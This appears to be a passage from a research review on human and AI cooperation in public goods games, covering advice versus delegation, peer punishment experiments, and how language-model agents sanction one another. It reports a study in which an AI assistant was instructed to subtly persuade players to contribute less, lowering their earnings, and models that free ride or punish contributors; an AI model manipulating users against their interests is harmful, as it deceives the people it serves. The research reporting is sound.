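Advice might be a good compromise if most people would rather not hand over control. Zhu and colleagues compared advice with delegation in a bargaining game, where 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Every group played three games, one with an adviser, one with a coach and one with a delegate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three, and players decided each turn whether to use the assistant.

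When players were asked which they would use again, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them. Yet groups did best with the delegate. In an earlier experiment, groups of people without AI captured 54% of the possible gains from trade. Having a delegate available raised this by about 8 percentage points, a coach by 3 and an adviser by less than 1. The delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for the three comparisons.

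Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players with an adviser changed 29% of the offers they asked it to suggest, and made the trade smaller more often than larger. After hearing their coach's criticism, players with a coach revised their own offer only 30% of the time. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their original decision 96% of the time.

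This explanation doesn't fit all of the data, because accepted trades that began with the AI were about as numerous and as valuable in the adviser games as in the delegate games. Most of the difference came from trades that people proposed without help, which were worth more when a delegate was available. Good offers from the delegates may have encouraged people to make better offers themselves, or skilled bargainers may have been more likely to play without the delegate. The size of the gain is also a little suspicious, because groups in the delegate games captured about 62% of the possible gains, while simulated groups made up entirely of the same agent captured only 60%.

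The study provides little evidence about commitment, since a player could delegate one turn and take back control on the next. A trade also benefits both sides immediately, so following good advice requires no sacrifice. The findings that carry over best to public goods games are that people often change or ignore advice, and that the form of help they like most may not help the group most.

Help that improves a person's own performance can also change how they treat others. In *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism*, Shirado et al. (2025) had 120 pairs of people drive cars towards each other in a game of chicken, where each driver would prefer the other to give way. Automatic steering assistance and a more realistic setting both improved performance, but realism encouraged drivers to reciprocate, while the assistance made them more self-centred.

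### Advice to give more and advice to give less

The largest test of advice on contributions is by Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*. They analysed 307 games with 1,283 people. Players started in groups of five and played five rounds of a collective-risk game. In each round, players received 10 tokens each, and the group had to contribute 6 per player or face an 80% chance that everyone would lose the rest. After each round, players saw the group's total but not individual contributions.

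In the control groups, players only chose a contribution. In the other groups, they first stated how much they planned to give, then received a message or talked to an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and could then change their contribution. Every member of a group received the same kind of advice. The assistant was instructed to persuade people to give either more or less. In half of the AI conditions, it also adapted its arguments to the player's answers to an earlier test of how much they valued other people's earnings. When urging more giving, for example, it appealed to cooperative players' sense of duty and described contributions to individualistic players as insurance.

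| Condition | Targets met, out of 5 | Average contribution, out of 10 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message urging more giving | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| AI urging more giving | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| AI urging more giving, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| AI urging less giving | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| AI urging less giving, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

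Cooperative advice had a clear effect in the first round, but the effect then faded, even though the assistant kept giving advice every round. Selfish advice had a larger effect that lasted throughout the game. People kept talking to the assistant, with the share who wrote to it and the number of messages staying fairly steady.

Some of this asymmetry comes from the game. Without advice, groups met 3.75 of the five targets on average, so cooperative advice could add at most 1.25 while selfish advice could remove all 3.75. Contributions without advice averaged only 0.3 tokens above the required 6, so a small reduction was enough to make many groups fail. The selfish assistant also suggested larger changes, giving 2 or 3 fewer tokens, while the cooperative one typically suggested giving 1 more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that selfish advice is more persuasive than equally strong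 cooperative advice.

Conditional cooperation may help explain why the effect of selfish advice lasted. If advice lowers contributions in one round, members see a lower total and expect less from one another in the next, so they give less even before the assistant speaks to them again. Møller and colleagues found that contributions depended on what had happened in earlier rounds. But the advice never stopped, so it is an inference that this dependence helps explain the lasting effect. An experiment that withdrew the assistant after two rounds would show whether contributions stayed low without it.

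If conditional cooperation were the only influence, the gains from cooperative advice should also have lasted. They probably faded because contributions above the target are wasted, which gives people a reason to cut back. One player told the assistant that the total had been 31 when they gave 8, so 7 might still be enough to reach 30. The gains might fade more slowly in the ordinary public goods game, where every extra token benefits the group, or faster, because there is no target to keep contributions from falling.

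People advised by the selfish assistant received bonuses 21 to 28% lower than those in the control groups. Giving less can reduce a player's own earnings. Suppose the other four members of a group give 24 tokens in total. A player who gives 6 completes the target and keeps 4. If the player gives 4 instead, the group falls short and the player has only a 20% chance of keeping 6 tokens, worth 1.2 on average. An adviser that maximised the player's earnings would recommend filling the gap whenever this takes fewer than 8 tokens, and otherwise giving nothing.

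Other AI advisers have had little or no effect on cooperation. Møller and colleagues suggest that many of them were built to supply missing information or improve people's reasoning, rather than to persuade. Among the studies they cite, *Norms in Conflict: Why AI Advisors Fail to Improve Human Coordination* (2026), by Qiao, Tabarrok and colleagues, attributes the failure to conflicting norms. If members disagree about what each fairly owes, telling them which contributions would be best for the group may not settle the disagreement. In Møller and colleagues' experiment, an equal share was an obvious standard, which may have helped the advice work.

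### Choices to settle before the game

A schedule is the safest starting format for instructions to the agent. For a game with a target, it should also specify how the agent responds to the running total and what it does if the group is slightly short in the last round. Principals can write their instructions in plain English if the agent turns them into a schedule and shows it to them for approval before play begins. Someone who wants the agent to free ride then has to approve a row of zeros. If the agent can talk to other members, the instructions should also forbid it to promise contributions that it won't make.

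**Right to revise.** If users can change the agent's rule only between games, or at fixed intervals in a game without a clear end, they can correct a bad rule without reacting to every disappointing round. Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window, in which the agent announces each action and carries it out unless the user objects in time. This might make people more willing to delegate, but in a public goods game it would also let them react in anger, which commitment prevents. One solution would be to allow a veto only when the agent departs from its schedule. For agents that act many times a second, a limit on the user's total losses is more practical than a veto.

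**Disclosure.** The 2021 preprint suggests telling the other members which agent each person has chosen, since public pledges have helped groups in similar games. A published schedule is stronger than an ordinary pledge if the others can check that the agent follows it. It also lets them tell a free rider from a conditional cooperator whose agent gave little because everyone else did. But others may exploit an unconditionally generous schedule, so disclosure suits conditional schedules better. Publishing each agent's contributions as well would help prevent the mistaken blame that occurred in the mixed groups.

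**Whose interest the agent serves.** A company that runs a shared service may want its assistant to encourage restraint, while the user expects advice on getting the most out of the service. In their experiment, Møller and colleagues instructed the assistant to influence people subtly, and the user could not choose its aim. An adviser should state whether it aims to maximise the user's earnings, the group's earnings or a mix of the two. Someone who delegates to an agent can see what this choice means in practice by checking what the agent's contribution schedule would earn for them and for everyone else in a few likely groups.

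## Deciding whether members may punish one another

When people respond to a free rider by contributing less, they also hurt the other contributors. Peer punishment lets them penalize the free rider instead. It usually raises contributions, but the fines and the cost of imposing them can exceed the group's gains.

### How large a fine has to be

To allow punishment, experimenters usually add a second stage to each round, in which members see what each of the others contributed and can then assign points to any of them. Members typically don't learn who punished whom. Each point usually costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target, as in Teo's tests with language models.

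At a marginal return of 0.4, a member who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12. If the other three members spend four points between them on punishment, they cancel that gain, and a fifth point turns it into a loss. A member who contributes only some tokens gains 0.6 for each one withheld, so one point cancels the gain from withholding five.

This assumes that people who contribute receive no points. If they do, keeping everything stops paying only when:

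3 × (points for keeping everything − points for contributing everything) > 12

Suppose a free rider receives six punishment points and someone who contributes everything receives three. The free rider loses only 9 tokens more than the contributor, so free riding is still more profitable.

Punishment is also expensive for the group. Each point destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, while each extra token contributed raises the group's total earnings by only 0.6 tokens. A point therefore has to raise contributions by about 6.7 tokens for the group to break even. Four points cost the group 16 tokens, more than the 12 it lost when one member kept everything. If that member contributes fully from then on, the group recovers the cost within two rounds.

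Punishing is a public good, because one member pays and everyone benefits. Suppose one member spends 4 points on a free rider, who then contributes 20 tokens in the next round. That contribution returns 8 tokens to each member, so the punisher comes out 4 ahead, while the two members who didn't punish come out 8 ahead. If groups change every round, the punisher gets nothing back. People who cared only about money would then never punish, so free riders would not be deterred.

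### Fehr and Gächter's experiments

Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction with 112 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups kept the same members throughout, and the experimenters reshuffled the others every round. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
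|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In groups that kept the same members, 82.5% of people contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. When punishment became available halfway through a session, contributions jumped before anyone had paid a fine.

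Unlike the usual fines, each point in this experiment took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round, and points became more expensive as one member assigned more of them to the same person. A lone free rider among three full contributors earns 44 tokens, so three points make free riding unprofitable. Those points cost 3 tokens in total if three members assign one each, but 4 if one member assigns them all.

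People often punished more than deterrence required. In groups that kept the same members, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. Each token below the others' average added about 0.42 points in these groups and 0.24 in the reshuffled ones. At typical earnings, those additional points took away roughly 1.3 and 0.7 tokens, while withholding a token gained 0.6. People in the reshuffled groups therefore had only a slight financial reason to contribute more, which may help explain why they contributed less.

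Allowing punishment raised earnings only after several rounds. Groups that kept the same members earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onwards, while reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds. In the last round, groups that kept the same members earned about 20% more with punishment. Their higher contributions alone would have raised earnings by about 41%, but punishment used up roughly half of that gain.

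Fehr and Gächter repeated the experiment in 2002 with a simpler fine of 3 tokens per point. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation* reports that contributions rose from round to round with punishment and fell without it. The punishers gained no money from punishing. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger, which they found was stronger the further a free rider fell below the group's standard. Their example is the American petrol queues of 1979, where drivers fought with people who pushed in and one person was shot dead. Anger may motivate people to punish when they have nothing to gain, but it doesn't keep the punishment proportionate.

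### Who punishes

In an ordinary experiment, people can punish only what others actually do, so someone in a generous group may never show how they would treat a free rider. The strategy method avoids this problem by asking people how they would respond to each possible case, but in the standard game each person would have to make 27,783 punishment decisions. *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment* (Cheung, 2012) used a smaller game with 123 people at an Australian university. They played in groups of three with a marginal return of 0.5, and each member had 6 tokens and could contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6. For each of the ten possible combinations of the other two members' contributions, people stated how many punishment points, from 0 to 3, they would assign to each of them. Keeping all 6 tokens instead of contributing them gained a member 3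 tokens, and a single punishment point at the usual rate cancelled that gain.

Cheung reports that half of the participants punished in at least one of the ten cases, although the game lasted only one round. They punished more the further the target's contribution fell below their own, and somewhat more when the third member had contributed a lot. A lone free rider can therefore expect more punishment than one of two free riders. High contributors adjusted their punishment most to the target's contribution, while low contributors' punishment varied little. Participants also contributed more when punishment was possible, even though they had received no feedback about anyone's choices, so expecting a fine was enough to raise contributions.

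Cheung describes an earlier strategy-method experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) in which cooperators punished mainly defectors, while defectors punished cooperators and defectors about equally. However, each punishment point in that experiment took more from a cooperator than from a defector, which may have made cooperators more attractive targets.

The cooperative minority that Camerer and Fehr describe may need only one willing punisher.

 

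In the hand model, a threat of punishment can raise contributions. The conditional cooperators settled at 7.3 tokens in the group with two of them, one unconditional contributor and one free rider. Suppose the unconditional contributor now threatens to spend five points on punishing anyone who keeps everything, and proportionately fewer on anyone who keeps less. If the free rider is selfish and believes the threat, they contribute 20. The conditional cooperators then see two members giving 20 and settle at 14.5, even if the threat doesn't influence them. If it does, everyone contributes 20 and the punisher never has to spend any points.

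The threat of punishment is much harder to carry out when most members are free riding. A member who is the only one to contribute, and puts in 20 tokens, earns only 8 that round, but punishing the three free riders would cost 15. One punisher can therefore maintain cooperation more easily than restore it after it has collapsed.

### When people punish contributors

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four kept the same members for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, with the usual marginal return and fine. Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher.

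The table shows average contributions in half of the cities. The last column, calculated from the change in contributions, is the number of points a group could assign per round without earning less than before.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Affordable points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 5.2 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 3.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 5.5 |
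| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | None |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | None |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | None |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment than in how harshly people punished free riders. Contributions were lower in cities with heavier antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

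In Boston, people assigned an average of 2.7 punishment points to each member who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. A free rider facing three such people would lose about 25 tokens, twice the gain from keeping everything. Where contributors also receive many points, their fines are closer to those of free riders, so people have less reason to contribute.

Revenge explains some antisocial punishment. People who had been punished in one round assigned more antisocial punishment in the next, even though they didn't know who had punished them. But Cheung found antisocial punishment in a single round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. Non-contributors who punished this way expected nearly three times as much punishment as non-contributors who didn't punish, which suggests they were retaliating in advance. They did not single out the highest contributors, so resentment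 of generous people is a less likely explanation.

Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries with a weaker rule of law and greater public tolerance of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Students from one city represent a whole country poorly, and these correlations don't establish a cause. First-round contributions were lower in the places where antisocial punishment later became heavy, so low trust may have helped cause both the low contributions and the punishment.

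### Retaliation and the cost to punishers

Members of these groups could take revenge only by guessing who had punished them. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let people punish their punishers. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. A 2004 version of the study reports that contributions declined whether groups kept the same members or changed them. Nikiforakis describes participants wasting their money on confrontations.

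The threat of retaliation makes punishment much more expensive. If the target returns every point at the usual rate, each point costs the original punisher 4 tokens instead of 1. Cancelling the 12 tokens that a free rider gained would then cost the punisher 16.

Punishers can do badly even without a separate retaliation stage. In *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), 104 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round each time. In some sessions, players could also pay 1 unit to make their partner lose 4. This option raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of choices in one version of the game and from 43% to 60% in another, where cooperation was worth more. Average earnings did not change significantly. The people who punished most tended to earn least, and in the first version, none of the five highest earners ever punished.

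The most successful players usually answered defection with defection. In a larger group, people can't defect against just one member, so the finding is weak evidence against punishment in public goods games. It does show that a group's punishers may bear a loss to provide a benefit that others enjoy.

### Longer games and a choice of groups

Gächter, Renner and Sefton replied in 2008 that ten rounds may be too few for punishment to pay off. They compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* reports that in the longer games, groups that could punish earned far more than groups that could not. Once potential free riders knew that others would punish them, members rarely had to. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* notes that people punished more freely at the very end, when nobody could respond.

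Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to models in which punishment is less likely to raise earnings, even in the long run, if people can use a wider range of strategies, including retaliation. The 50-round result is therefore most relevant to groups whose members have little opportunity to retaliate.

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose repeatedly between a group with sanctions and one without, a design that researchers have since tried with language models. Most people avoided the sanctioning group at first, but almost everyone eventually moved there and contributed heavily. This suggests that initial reluctance doesn't reliably predict whether people will accept sanctions once they have seen the results. But members of that group could also reward one another, so fines may not have been the only reason people joined.

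### What determines whether the group gains

Most of these experiments changed one or two features of the game at a time. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features together, including group size, the number of rounds and whether members could talk. It tested 360 conditions with 7,100 people recruited online, and paired each game that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical one that did not.

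The welfare scale runs from 0, which is what a group earns if nobody contributes, to 1, which is what it earns if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes. In the usual game, those totals are 80 and 128 tokens. A group with one free rider and three full contributors earns 116 tokens, or 0.75 on the scale. If the contributors assign four punishment points to the free rider, the group's earnings fall to 100 and its welfare to 0.42.

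Alsobay and colleagues first ran a broad set of games to look for patterns, then tested 20 new pairs of conditions, with 8 to 12 games in each condition. In the new games, punishment raised contributions from 74% to 82% of the endowment, but average welfare fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.68, which was borderline statistically significant. The effect on welfare varied widely between settings. Punishment raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best of the new settings and lowered it from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst.

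To find out what made the difference, they trained a statistical model on the first set of games and used it to predict welfare in the second. They then scrambled the values of one feature at a time. The more the model's errors grew, the more its predictions had depended on that feature.

| Feature | Effect on how well punishment worked | Increase in error when scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Members can communicate | Better | 60% |
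| Tokens start in the pot and members withdraw them | Better if members can withdraw part, worse if they must choose all or nothing | 18% |
| More rounds | Better only if members can communicate | 11.5% |
| Members can also reward one another | Better | 4.6% |
| Each token spent on punishment takes more from the target | Almost none | About 0% |

Communication may help because members can agree on what they expect from one another and whom to punish, though the experiment did not test why it helps. Letting members see one another's earnings weakened the benefit of longer games, perhaps because it showed contributors that free riders earned more, or because it helped people retaliate.

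The last row is surprising because the deterrence calculation depends directly on how much each point takes away. Alsobay and colleagues caution that their model may have missed a real effect. Another possibility is that people often punish more than they need to, as they did in Zurich and Boston, so even a weaker fine would deter free riding.

These online participants contributed about three quarters of their tokens without punishment, compared with 37.5% in the Zurich groups that kept the same members. Their contributions had less room to rise, which may partly explain the lower average welfare. The experiment did not compare populations, so it can't show whether communication would prevent antisocial punishment in places where it is common.

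### When to allow punishment

The case for allowing punishment is strongest under these conditions:

- **Contributions are low or falling.** If members of a group of four already contribute 18 of 20 tokens each, full cooperation would raise the group's earnings by only 4.8 tokens a round, barely enough to pay for one point.
- **Members can talk to one another, and the group will stay together for a long time.** More rounds give the group time to recover the early costs, but in the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues they helped only when people could communicate.
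- **Retaliation is difficult.** Hiding who punished whom is one precaution, although it was not among the features that best predicted welfare in that experiment.
- **Nobody profits from the fines.** Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, warn against giving outsiders who punish a financial motive to do so.

A trial with a comparison group is safer than relying on judgement. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 experts and 500 laypeople to predict earnings with punishment in the new games, and none did better than the statistical model. On average, the experts were no more accurate than the laypeople.

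Two warning signs appear before the group's earnings have fallen far. One is low contributions in the first round, which preceded heavy antisocial punishment in the 16-city experiment. The other is punishment of members who contributed at least as much as their punishers. With the usual payoffs, punishment no longer deters a selfish member once free riders can expect at most four more punishment points than full contributors.

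In the Zurich groups whose members stayed the same, 89% of those punished for contributing less than the full amount gave more in the next round. If most punished members don't give more, or if they start punishing contributors, the fines are probably provoking revenge. A fall in punishment is a good sign only if contributions hold up. If both fall, contributors may have become afraid to punish.

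The organiser can also compare contributions with those in a similar group that cannot punish. With the usual payoffs, the group loses money if punishment raises contributions by fewer than 6.7 tokens per punishment point. Early losses are normal, but if they continue past the first several rounds without shrinking, the organiser should suspend punishment.

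## Making sanctions work when some members are AI agents

Peer punishment works on people because free riders dislike losing money and other members dislike free riding enough to pay to fine them. Neither condition is certain to hold when some members are AI agents. People may not bother to fine an agent, an agent may not change its behavior after being fined, and an agent with the power to punish may never use it or may fine the wrong members. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

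### Whether people sanction an AI member

In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), 1,988 people in the United States played 20 rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, with the usual endowment and marginal return. Every player was a person, but the experimenters told players in some groups that the other three members were machines. This deception separates the effect of the label from the effect of how a real program plays.

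In some conditions, members could reward or punish each of the others after every round. Either choice cost 4 tokens. A reward gave the recipient 12 tokens and a punishment took away 12, the same amount a member gains by keeping all 20 tokens instead of contributing them. The table shows how many fewer tokens people contributed when they thought their partners were machines.

| What members could see and do | Gap in contributions (95% confidence interval) |
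|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each member's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and either punish or reward | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Punishment alone and rewards alone each raised people's contributions about as much with partners they believed were machines as with human partners, so the machine penalty remained. Only the two combined eliminated it, which Makovi and colleagues had not predicted.

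Compared with people who had only one of the two tools, people with both contributed 1.8 tokens more with supposed machines and 1 token less with human partners. The drop with human partners could be due to chance, but it accounts for about a third of the reduction in the gap between human and machine partners. With both tools, the interval still allows a gap of up to 2.3 tokens, and it overlaps with the interval for punishment alone.

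One possible explanation is that people who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if to see whether the rewards would continue. People with human partners kept their contributions steady. The difference disappeared when members could also punish. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

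People rarely punished supposed machines. They used about 4% of their opportunities to do so, or about ten punishments per group in the whole game, compared with 2% for human partners. These numbers are too small for a reliable comparison. Rewards were much more common, and people gave them less often to supposed machines (47% of opportunities) than to human partners (73%). Since punishment was so rare, the threat of it probably had more effect than the punishments themselves. People who believed all their partners were machines responded to this threat as strongly as anyone else, which suggests that an AI member could deter human free riders.

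The evidence for rewards has limits. Each reward added 8 tokens to the group's earnings. The experimenters paid for these, but in a real group somebody would have to provide the money. Data collection ended in November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The experimenters tested sanctions only in groups where all three partners were supposedly machines. Without sanctions, people who thought that only one or two of their partners were machines contributed as much as people in all-human groups, so a mixed group may have no shortfall in contributions for sanctions to correct.

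How people treat a machine can depend on who receives its earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) had 899 people choose between ways of dividing money with a partner. People picked the more generous division 30% of the time with a human partner, about 24% with a machine whose earnings went to a person, and 9% with a machine whose earnings went to nobody. A partner's kindness made them more generous only when a person received the partner's earnings.

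When the instructions left out who would receive the machine's earnings, people were about as selfish as when the machine kept the money. Assuming that nobody received the earnings gave these players an excuse to be selfish, and 42% of them did so, compared with 18% of observers who read the same instructions but had no money at stake.

This experiment concerned earnings, not fines, but people may likewise see little point in fining a machine if nobody loses the money. Telling members who pays the fine might help, but it might not be enough, since describing an AI as acting for a person barely changed how people treated it in the bargaining game by Godazgar and colleagues. Another option is to have the agent behave more fairly. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people knew they were playing with machines, yet cooperated as much with the fair agents as with other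 people.

### Whether a fine changes what the agent does

The supposed machines in the experiment by Makovi and colleagues were people, who had reason to avoid fines. Five punishment points take away 15 tokens, more than the 12 that a member gains by keeping everything. But if an agent's rule ignores its earnings and nobody bears its losses, it will keep everything however large the fine is. The punishers still pay 5 tokens each time and get nothing in return.

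A fine can change an agent's behaviour directly if the agent's objective includes the fine, for example because it is instructed to maximise earnings after fines. The agent must also be able to see the fine and work out what caused it. Otherwise, the fine has to reach a principal who cares about the loss and can change the agent.

Sanctions take longer to work when they rely on the principal to change the agent's rule. Suppose a principal can revise the rule only after ten rounds. Free riding can earn the principal up to 120 tokens in that time, so the fines have to total more than 120 to make it unprofitable, and they won't improve the agent's behaviour before the revision. Announcing the fines before principals write their instructions is much cheaper, because a principal who expects to lose money from free riding may never ask for it.

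Even an agent with the right objective may not respond to the size of a penalty. Similarly, when Huynh and colleagues told five models to value only their own cash, three did not respond to the size of the risk.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, found something similar with stated intentions. They gave five language models the profiles of 104 imaginary people and asked how willing each would be to help in six situations, such as donating, volunteering and recycling. Financial incentives worked well on the 54 real people who answered the same questions. Only two of the models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, reliably responded to the incentives by becoming more willing to help in all six situations, and they changed less than people did. Rules backed by an authority had the most consistent effect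 across models. An operator might therefore do better to state the required contribution as a rule than to expect agents to infer it from the fine. But the models gained or lost nothing by their answers, so the results are weak evidence about what agents would do in a game.

Sanctions can also come from the system instead of other members. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market with 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3, each told to care only about its own earnings. Every agent produced one good and needed two others, and could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. From round 51, the experimenters added programs that always cheated, and by round 151 there were 16 of them. The table shows earnings per ordinary agent in five of the simulation's eight versions.

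| Sanctions | Rounds 1–50, no added cheaters | Rounds 151–200, 16 added cheaters | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Agents can cut ties with cheaters | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic fines, then suspension | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Agents pay to file complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

In the third version, an agent that cheated in more than 40% of its recent trades received a warning, then rising fines, and finally a three-round suspension. These penalties made no difference to earnings until the cheaters arrived. The cheaters followed a fixed script, so fines could not have changed their behavior, and any benefit probably came from suspending them. Cutting ties also works on an agent that ignores fines. But Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

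They attribute the poor result for peer punishment to each agent leaving the punishing to others, but this can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as one without sanctions, yet the market with peer punishment earned 40% less even before the cheaters arrived. The agents may have wasted money on punishment, or the option to punish may have distracted them from trading.

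### Whether agents punish or reward one another

Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between groups with and without sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the same choice. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of the two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put in that group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided among the group's members. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing the other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

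The agents could not communicate, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't take revenge on a particular member. The prompt described the game without giving the agents a goal. The first row of the table is from the original experiment with people, and the second figure in that row is for the final rounds.

| Players | Average contribution | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Pattern over time |
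|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | More cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | More cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | More cooperative |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | More cooperative |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | Less cooperative |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | Fixed |
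| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | Fixed |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | Unstable |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | Unstable |

The four ordinary models built up cooperation and kept it. The reasoning models did worse, in three ways. Agents using o1-mini left the group with sanctions and eventually contributed nothing. Agents using o3-mini at low and medium reasoning kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. The other two reasoning models swung between cooperating and free riding, but each had only one run, so this may not be their typical behaviour.

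In one explanation of its choice, o1-mini wrote that the group without sanctions could not enforce cooperation, so o1-mini should contribute nothing there. The models with higher cooperation rates explained their choices in terms of the group's benefit. Changing the payoffs and rewriting the prompt as a story had little effect on the behaviour of Llama and o1-mini.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the later tests by Kumar and colleagues and in *CoopEval* don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models free ride. Those tests also don't show whether current models would join a group with sanctions. The goal given in the prompt may matter more than the type of model. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated well here, where the prompt gave no goal, but when Ng and Shen told the same model to care only about itself, the market with peer punishment did badly.

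Every model gave more rewards than punishments, while people did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence. A possible simpler explanation is that there was hardly anyone to punish, since no agent in groups of the four ordinary models ever gave 5 tokens or fewer. Adding a scripted free rider to these groups would show whether the agents punish free riding when it occurs.

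Preferring rewards also made sense in this game. A reward only moves a token from one member to another, but a punishment point destroys 4 tokens. Llama agents contributed the most and would have earned about 51 tokens a round each if nobody had punished, but they earned 47. GPT-4o agents contributed less, never punished, and earned 48. The o3-mini agents at high reasoning earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

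Rewards don't encourage contributions if all members reward one another equally. In a group of seven, a member who keeps all 20 tokens ends up about 15 tokens better off than by contributing them, so full contributors would need to receive at least 16 tokens more in rewards than free riders. Giving the free rider six extra punishment points would have the same effect.

### Punishing unfairness and overuse

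In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities* (AAAI 2026), Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models punish clear unfairness. In each of 60 trials, one player proposed how to split $30 with another. The agent, as an outsider, could either accept the split and keep its own $10, or pay part of the $10 to wipe out the proposer's earnings.

People punished less often when the split was fairer or the punishment cost more. The GPT models came closest to this pattern, although they punished very unfair splits more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly all unequal splits and largely ignored the cost. Llama 3 8B also punished often but distinguished less between cases, and Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished at all. An agent that ignores the cost would be a reliable deterrent but could easily spend more on punishment than the group gains from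 it.

An outsider can judge a single split more easily than a group member can work out who is contributing too little. In Teo's public goods game, for example, several Qwen 2.5 models punished higher contributors more than lower ones.

Giving agents an explicit norm could help them punish the right members. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated ten agents drawing on a resource that regrows, such as fish in a lake. The group set a limit on individual harvests, and agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish members who exceeded it. With simple programmed agents, disabling punishment in round 15 made the resource run down faster.

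When Gupta and colleagues tested language models, they kept punishment available and removed other parts of the system instead. Groups lasted 27 rounds on average when agents could vote on a norm but not learn from more successful members, 18 when they could learn but not vote, and 16 when they could do neither. A shared norm therefore seems to help LLM agents manage a resource, but the experiment doesn't show whether punishment does.

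Agents can punish when researchers assign them that role. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents with assigned strategies shared restaurant bills, and explicit punishment strengthened cooperation. An operator who wants an agent to punish should probably give it a precise rule rather than rely on it to choose one.

### Choosing the sanctions

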